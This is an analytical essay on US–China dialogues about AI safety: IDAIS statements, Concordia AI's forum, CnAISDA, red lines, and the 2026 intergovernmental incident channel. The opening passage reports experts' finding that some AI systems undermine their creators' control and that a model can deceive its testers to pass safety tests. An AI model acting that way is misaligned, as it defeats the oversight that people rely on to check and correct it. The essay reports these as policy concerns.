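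In July 2025, the participants wrote in Shanghai that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at control, and gave case studies. Concordia AI observed that previous statements had placed the risks largely in the future. The participants again recommended safety tests before and after release, and red lines, which were now to be "verifiable" and accompanied by an international body to coordinate on standards. They also made a newer recommendation, that systems be safe by design, because a model that deceives its testers can pass a test without being safe.

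The London statement shifted the focus from loss of control of AI, which it lists only among the broader risks ahead, to people using AI to attack others. The signatories wrote that, on current trends, groups or individuals with very few resources would have some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. The statement is also much more specific about what to do. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the full text in both languages. The signatories proposed that governments and developers jointly set capability thresholds that trigger tests before release and, where necessary, a delay, and write these into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Developers would give verified defenders early access to models so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them.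 Companies that publish their models' weights would filter the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, though the signatories accept that this is no lasting solution on its own. Governments would also require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders.

This agenda should be easier for China and the United States to accept, because much of it fits Sheehan's idea of safety in parallel. For instance, the signatories ask leading countries to build their own capacity to evaluate models. They also ask those countries to share information about AI-enabled cyber threats with one another, which is harder to accept because Washington and Beijing accuse each other of hacking.

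### A signed statement and an open stage

IDAIS and Concordia AI's forum have different uses, mainly because IDAIS meets in private and the forum has an audience. IDAIS participants negotiate and publish a single text, so they can give officials a page of proposals signed by Turing Award winners from both countries. The forum produces nothing equivalent. But the IDAIS text leaves out the arguments that led to it. Someone who wants to know how far Chinese and Western experts disagree about spending, regulation or open weights will learn more from the forum, where speakers can contradict one another and don't have to reach agreement.

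Privacy also seems to help bring in companies. Leading companies were missing from the speakers at Concordia AI's 2024 forum, but that year Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the one in Venice. Bowman signed again in Shanghai, as did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun. IDAIS has had more success with companies than the open forum had by 2024, but that success is limited, as nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba signed any of its first four statements.

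After a meeting, IDAIS relies on its participants to take the statement to people with authority. SAIF does research and advises other organisations, but the consensus statements come out only about once or twice a year, and none assigns anyone to check whether governments or companies have responded. Concordia AI can work on the same proposal between meetings through its advisory work and monitoring platform, but it lacks the standing to say that leading scientists on both sides have agreed to something. One obvious way to divide the work would be for IDAIS to settle what a threshold should prevent and for Concordia AI to help Chinese developers test for it.

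The idea of AI safety as a global public good does appear to have passed between the International Dialogues and Concordia AI. Five months after the Venice dialogue, Concordia AI published *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* with the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. The heads of both partners, Cuéllar and Trager, had signed the Venice statement. The three organisations released the report in February 2025 at a Paris seminar they ran with two Tsinghua institutes on the sidelines of the French AI summit.

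### Other channels

In its Spring 2024 report, Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. That count predates three of the five IDAIS meetings, Concordia AI's 2025 crisis workshop and the Track 1.5 talks in Beijing in August 2026. It is also a poor measure of how much contact there is, since one dialogue may meet only once while another continues for years.

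These channels produce different things. The long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, for example, has published a glossary of American and Chinese definitions. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* contrasts that dialogue with IDAIS, which it describes as technical rather than concerned with policy. That description fits the founders of IDAIS better than it fits their statements, which are addressed largely to governments and by 2026 discussed legal thresholds and DNA screening.

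#### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is closer to the state. Its founders announced it at a side event of the Paris summit and described it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and others. Those institutes are mostly government bodies, while CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), it started with eight: Tsinghua, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, three state-backed laboratories and two government-affiliated think tanks.

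The association claimed official support from the beginning, but no official confirmed it publicly until that July, when Huo Fupeng of China's economic planning agency did so at WAIC. The safety plenary where he spoke was CnAISDA's first major public activity since its launch. Official backing does not settle what authority the association would have inside China or whether it could test models, both of which Concordia AI had asked about in its newsletter.

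A foreign safety institute that wants a Chinese partner with government approval can go to CnAISDA. Concordia AI is not a founding member of CnAISDA and does not have the same standing. However, at CnAISDA's launch in Paris, Yao cited Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* reports as evidence that Chinese safety research was growing.

#### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the evidence on advanced AI that governments commissioned after the British summit. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group for the interim edition of May 2024, which Tse cited in Seoul. Through her, the organisation helped describe the risks to governments, though she was one of many writers. Unlike a dialogue statement, the report assesses research and does not make recommendations.

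### The same people in several rooms

The lists of participants overlap. At least six people signed all of the first four IDAIS statements, and 21 of the 32 who signed in Shanghai had signed an earlier one. At least nine speakers at Concordia AI's 2024 forum have signed an IDAIS statement, including Bengio, Xue and Zeng Yi. All three Chinese institutes that have hosted IDAIS are founding members of CnAISDA. The three people who founded IDAIS with Bengio are senior advisers to the 2026 edition of the report he chairs.

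The organisers also know one another. Heide was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Tse is a policy affiliate, and both contributed to the Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Fynn HEIDE* (2025). *Safe AI Forum*, a page for applicants to the MATS research training programme, lists Yawen Duan under Concordia AI, but his biography there describes him as a senior researcher at SAIF, which suggests that he moved from one to the other. Heide also co-wrote the 2023 study by Guest and colleagues that judged such dialogues promising, so that verdict came partly from someone helping to start one.

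Meeting repeatedly has advantages. People who met at Ditchley Park did not have to explain their basic worries again in Beijing, which may be why they moved from a general warning to five red lines in five months. If a government closes one channel, the participants can still reach each other through another. They can also take an unfinished idea from a private meeting to a public one, as the report on global public goods suggests.

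But the overlap makes agreement look wider than it is. If IDAIS, CnAISDA's speakers and the International AI Safety Report all warn about loss of control, a reader might count three independent judgements when some of the same scientists are involved in all three. Scientists who think the danger is far-fetched also have little reason to sign a statement about it. Those who are absent or sceptical may be the people who most need persuading.

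The Shanghai meeting brought in 11 new signatories. Two of them, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at CAICT, the state think tank that tests models and helps write Chinese standards. Their signatures probably matter more than those of another two eminent professors would have, because CAICT can put an agreed test into use.

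## Does this kind of dialogue work?

Dialogue can help participants learn something or agree on a text without leading companies to change how they build and release models, or governments to act. Agreement among participants is easy to document. Companies and governments have both taken steps since 2024, but it is much harder to show that they did so because of unofficial dialogue.

### What participants learned

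The five IDAIS statements show that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on a text. It is harder to tell whether participants learn from each other, because learning happens in private and most of the people who report it helped to run the meetings. One specific example comes from R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the talks between Brookings and Tsinghua. He told Brookings that it was important to hear from Beijing what Americans often complain about, that technology outpaces their government. An American who had assumed that the Chinese state had AI firmly under control would have learned something from that.

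His colleague Ryan Hass described progress as "very jagged", with meetings that seem to achieve nothing and then sudden advances. One fruitless meeting is therefore weak evidence of failure, but people can use the same reasoning to excuse a dialogue that never achieves anything.

### What companies did

At the Seoul summit, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks by the French summit of February 2025. The frameworks were to set out how the developers would assess severe risks, what level of risk they would not accept and what they would do if a model reached it. Later in 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments.

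In December 2024, a Chinese industry alliance under CAICT released commitments that closely follow the Seoul text. Seventeen companies signed them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. CnAISDA reissued the commitments at WAIC in 2025 with slightly more on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign the second time.

Chinese companies did more on safety in 2026. Five of the ten developers in the July count published safety evaluations. In the autumn, Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and limits on the hacking abilities of Moonshot's model Kimi.

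These real changes in practice go beyond the situation in 2025. But a new department or a limit on one model's hacking abilities does not by itself fulfil the Seoul commitments, which call for a published framework with thresholds. Dialogue is also only one possible cause of the changes. ByteDance's head of research signed an IDAIS statement in 2024, but in the two years that followed, his company also had regulation, stronger models and alarming incidents to react to.

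### What governments did

The Biden administration had to push for the first official talks. One of its officials recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was unreceptive at first, partly because of American export controls. It changed its mind after seeing that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside.

The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Beijing treated them as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, recalls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that American technical experts described shared dangers and Chinese diplomats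 complained about chip controls. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, which let the two sides arrive with different ideas of the agenda.

That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, Concordia AI credits the Geneva dialogue with producing this agreement. But MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that each country already wanted the restraint for its own reasons, so the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it.

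The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk for almost two years. The Trump administration at first dismissed AI safety, according to the official in ChinaTalk. Xi told Trump in autumn 2025 that their countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, as Concordia AI reported in AI Safety in China, but no dialogue followed.

MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly. Five weeks later in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, alarm about Mythos did more to restart the talks than two years of expert meetings.

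Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that talks could begin within eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. On 20 September, he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

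*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) describes it more precisely as the first official dialogue devoted solely to AI since Trump returned to office.

The leaders met in Washington that week. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", but on 26 September both governments announced they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*,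 2026).

After Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the nuclear statement, but by late November neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

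#### Who deserves credit for the incident channel?

Experts had proposed something like the channel before Bessent did. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggested a communication mechanism for AI incidents in May 2026. On 3 September, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recommended starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Concordia AI had co-hosted its closed workshop on crisis coordination the year before. Another group, the Institute for Security and Technology, held quiet preparatory meetings in Shanghai and Beijing before the May summit, according to *Ahead of Beijing* by Steven Kelly, the group's chief trust officer.

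All of this shows the order of events, but not whether the dialogue influenced them. Hotlines are also an obvious idea, since Washington and Moscow agreed on one in 1963. A hotline may also go unanswered. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua comparison

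If any Track II dialogue on AI has influenced the two governments, the one between Brookings and Tsinghua is a good candidate. It has run for seven years, Hass and Edelman have both worked in government, and Xiao represents the Chinese side. It covers AI in national security, which is also the subject of the leaders' two clearest statements.

Edelman told Brookings that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every question, so outsiders look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap. He said governments can then adopt an idea or deny any connection with it. He compared this to a UN group of cybersecurity experts, whose conclusions governments were free to ignore.

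When they discussed the dialogue's record in July 2026, neither man credited it with the nuclear statement. The dialogue had already been running for about five years when the two governments arrived in Geneva with mismatched agendas. Hass advised them to agree on an agenda before meeting again. Bessent's narrower talks fit that advice, but McGuire and others had also urged a narrow scope.

Because Track II dialogue is deniable, its influence is hard to trace even where it exists. The lack of a documented effect is therefore only weak evidence against such dialogue, including Concordia AI's. Without a documented effect, though, claims of success need support from someone other than the organisers.

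### Following red lines into policy

Red lines are easier to trace because they appear in a series of dated documents.

| Date | Document | Connection with earlier work | What the connection supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | IDAIS Beijing statement, with five red lines | Starting point of this trail | – |
| May 2024 | Tse's speech in Seoul | Tse cited two of the five lines | Influence, among people who already agreed |
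| May 2024 | Companies' Seoul commitments, with risk thresholds | Published two months after the Beijing statement | Sequence only |
| December 2024 | Chinese companies' domestic commitments | Closely follow the Seoul text | Influence of the official summit |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA's founding document, with "early warning thresholds" | Several of its leaders had signed IDAIS statements | Sequence; influence is plausible |
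| July 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Concordia AI co-wrote it | Influence of Concordia AI; a debt to IDAIS is likely |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Concordia AI works on national standards | Sequence only |

The domestic commitments by Chinese companies are the best evidence that an international text changed a Chinese one, but they were modelled on a text from a summit that governments organised. The 2025 framework is the clearest case of Concordia AI putting the idea into usable form. The accompanying tests also drew directly on foreign practice, since Shanghai AI Lab ran them with software from Britain's AI safety institute, according to AI Frontiers.

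TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, produced the 2026 framework. Experts' ideas could reach the whole industry through such a document, and Concordia AI may be able to contribute through its role in Chinese standard-setting. But a committee seat doesn't prove that it wrote any of the framework. Showing influence would require matching a clause to an earlier proposal and finding a draft or a participant to confirm where the clause came from.

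Governments have made less progress on red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander would put them off until the two countries have rebuilt a minimum of trust. The leaders' nuclear and military statements do draw lines, but these restrict what people may hand over to a machine, while most of the scientists' red lines restrict what the machine may do.

### Does Beijing respond only to pressure?

McGuire doubts that China will negotiate in good faith. He argues that Beijing fears falling behind the United States more than it fears terrorists with dangerous models, and that it uses safety talks to seek American technology. In his view, Beijing also distrusts arms control, and nobody could verify its compliance with an AI agreement. He adds that Chinese leaders never experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which pushed Washington and Moscow into their first serious nuclear agreements.

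He would still talk, but only about safety, while tightening export controls. He estimates that the American lead could grow from eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing would then have reason to want limits on American AI, and to keep its own promises for fear of reprisal.

MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the talks should pursue Sheehan's "safety in parallel" rather than a negotiation. Neither country would then have to trust the other to honour a bargain. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials also argue that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That benefit doesn't depend on Beijing's sincerity. Neither reply addresses the case McGuire cares about most, in which safety requires a country to give up capabilities it wants.

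Recent events do not settle the dispute. Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. This evidently did not end the talks, since Xi still reached an understanding with Trump. But the understanding required no visible sacrifice from China, so it is poor evidence that pressure produces concessions.

This objection mainly concerns talks between governments. Concordia AI cannot offer chips or sign a treaty, and its work with Chinese developers may be useful even if Beijing would never accept a binding limit. The objection does count against the final step of Concordia AI's theory of change, in which expert agreements reach official talks.

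### Agreement without authority

Most people who attend AI safety dialogues already believe that frontier AI is dangerous, and few of them have the authority to order others to act. This is equally true of Concordia AI's forum and IDAIS.

Xiao describes the problem as an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and safety groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks but governments have the power to act on it. She wants more regular channels between these groups and governments, which is an argument for including officials in the dialogue. But she also writes that experts already discuss many of the technical issues and that the main obstacles are political, in which case another statement by scientists would add little.

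Even if dialogue persuades leaders, they may lack the means to follow through. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, endorsement by leaders yields "a channel rather than a process". Concordia AI is better placed to address this problem than a group that only holds meetings, because it helps write Chinese standards and company frameworks, but it has no comparable role in writing American rules.

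### Serving the state's diplomacy

Concordia AI depends for its main event on WAIC, which it describes as having "strong political backing". In July 2026, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg observes that Beijing can present itself as the responsible power while Trump publicly rejects guardrails. Distinguished foreigners help that image by discussing safety in Shanghai, regardless of what they say on stage.

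The objection applies to Concordia AI more than to IDAIS, which has met in four countries and writes its statements in private. Official talks serve state diplomacy by definition. Kelly answers that staying away does not reduce the risk and leaves Americans out while others write the rules. Concordia AI can also point to its own publications, which include poor results for Chinese models. It is harder to judge whether speakers at its forum could criticise Chinese policy as freely, since people who expect trouble may decline the invitation or soften their remarks.

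### Leaking capabilities

Comparing safety methods might help a rival build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides this worry into four risks: joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. Training a model on human feedback is an example of the first risk, because it makes the model both safer and more useful.

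They then compare four areas of research:

- *Verification* means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used. It mostly confirms known facts and so seldom advances capabilities, but inspectors in a data centre could learn about its equipment.
- *Protocols* include safety frameworks and rules for reporting incidents. They write down what both sides already know, which leaves little to leak.
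- *Infrastructure*, such as shared software or computing power, can serve ordinary AI development too, and a partner could hide a backdoor in it.
- *Evaluations* can reveal sensitive information, above all when they test for help with weapons.

Bucknall and colleagues judge the first two more suitable for cooperation between rivals, without ruling out the others. Several of these researchers work for SAIF or take part in these dialogues, so they have an interest in finding areas where rivals can cooperate safely, though readers can check their reasoning.

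By this standard, most of Concordia AI's exchange is low-risk. Its forum is public and its risk framework is a protocol. Its database of tests needs more care, since a reader might learn something dangerous from a detailed biological test. The official incident channel is also fairly safe, but the exchange on testing that Bessent described could become sensitive once experts move from general methods to actual results.

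Excessive caution also has drawbacks. The United States put the Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the second IDAIS meeting, on its trade blacklist in March 2025. The listing does not forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers predicted that it would discourage exchange because the legal boundary is unclear.

### Safety as containment

Many Chinese experts fear that Washington will use safety to hold China back. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on testing and incidents, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. She also warns against using security to justify restrictions on open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers.

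The fear is reasonable, since McGuire's plan pairs safety talks with an effort to widen the American lead. MacCarthy and Schonander propose to reassure Beijing by keeping export controls and pressure on open-source models out of the dialogue. That may protect the agenda, but Chinese officials will still notice if Washington announces new chip restrictions in the week of a summit.

The suspicion is directed mainly at official talks, but it also affects Concordia AI. Because the group promotes red lines similar to those of Western companies, it could appear to be importing foreign limits into China. That charge is harder to defend because Concordia AI wrote its framework with a Chinese state laboratory, for Chinese developers to adopt voluntarily.
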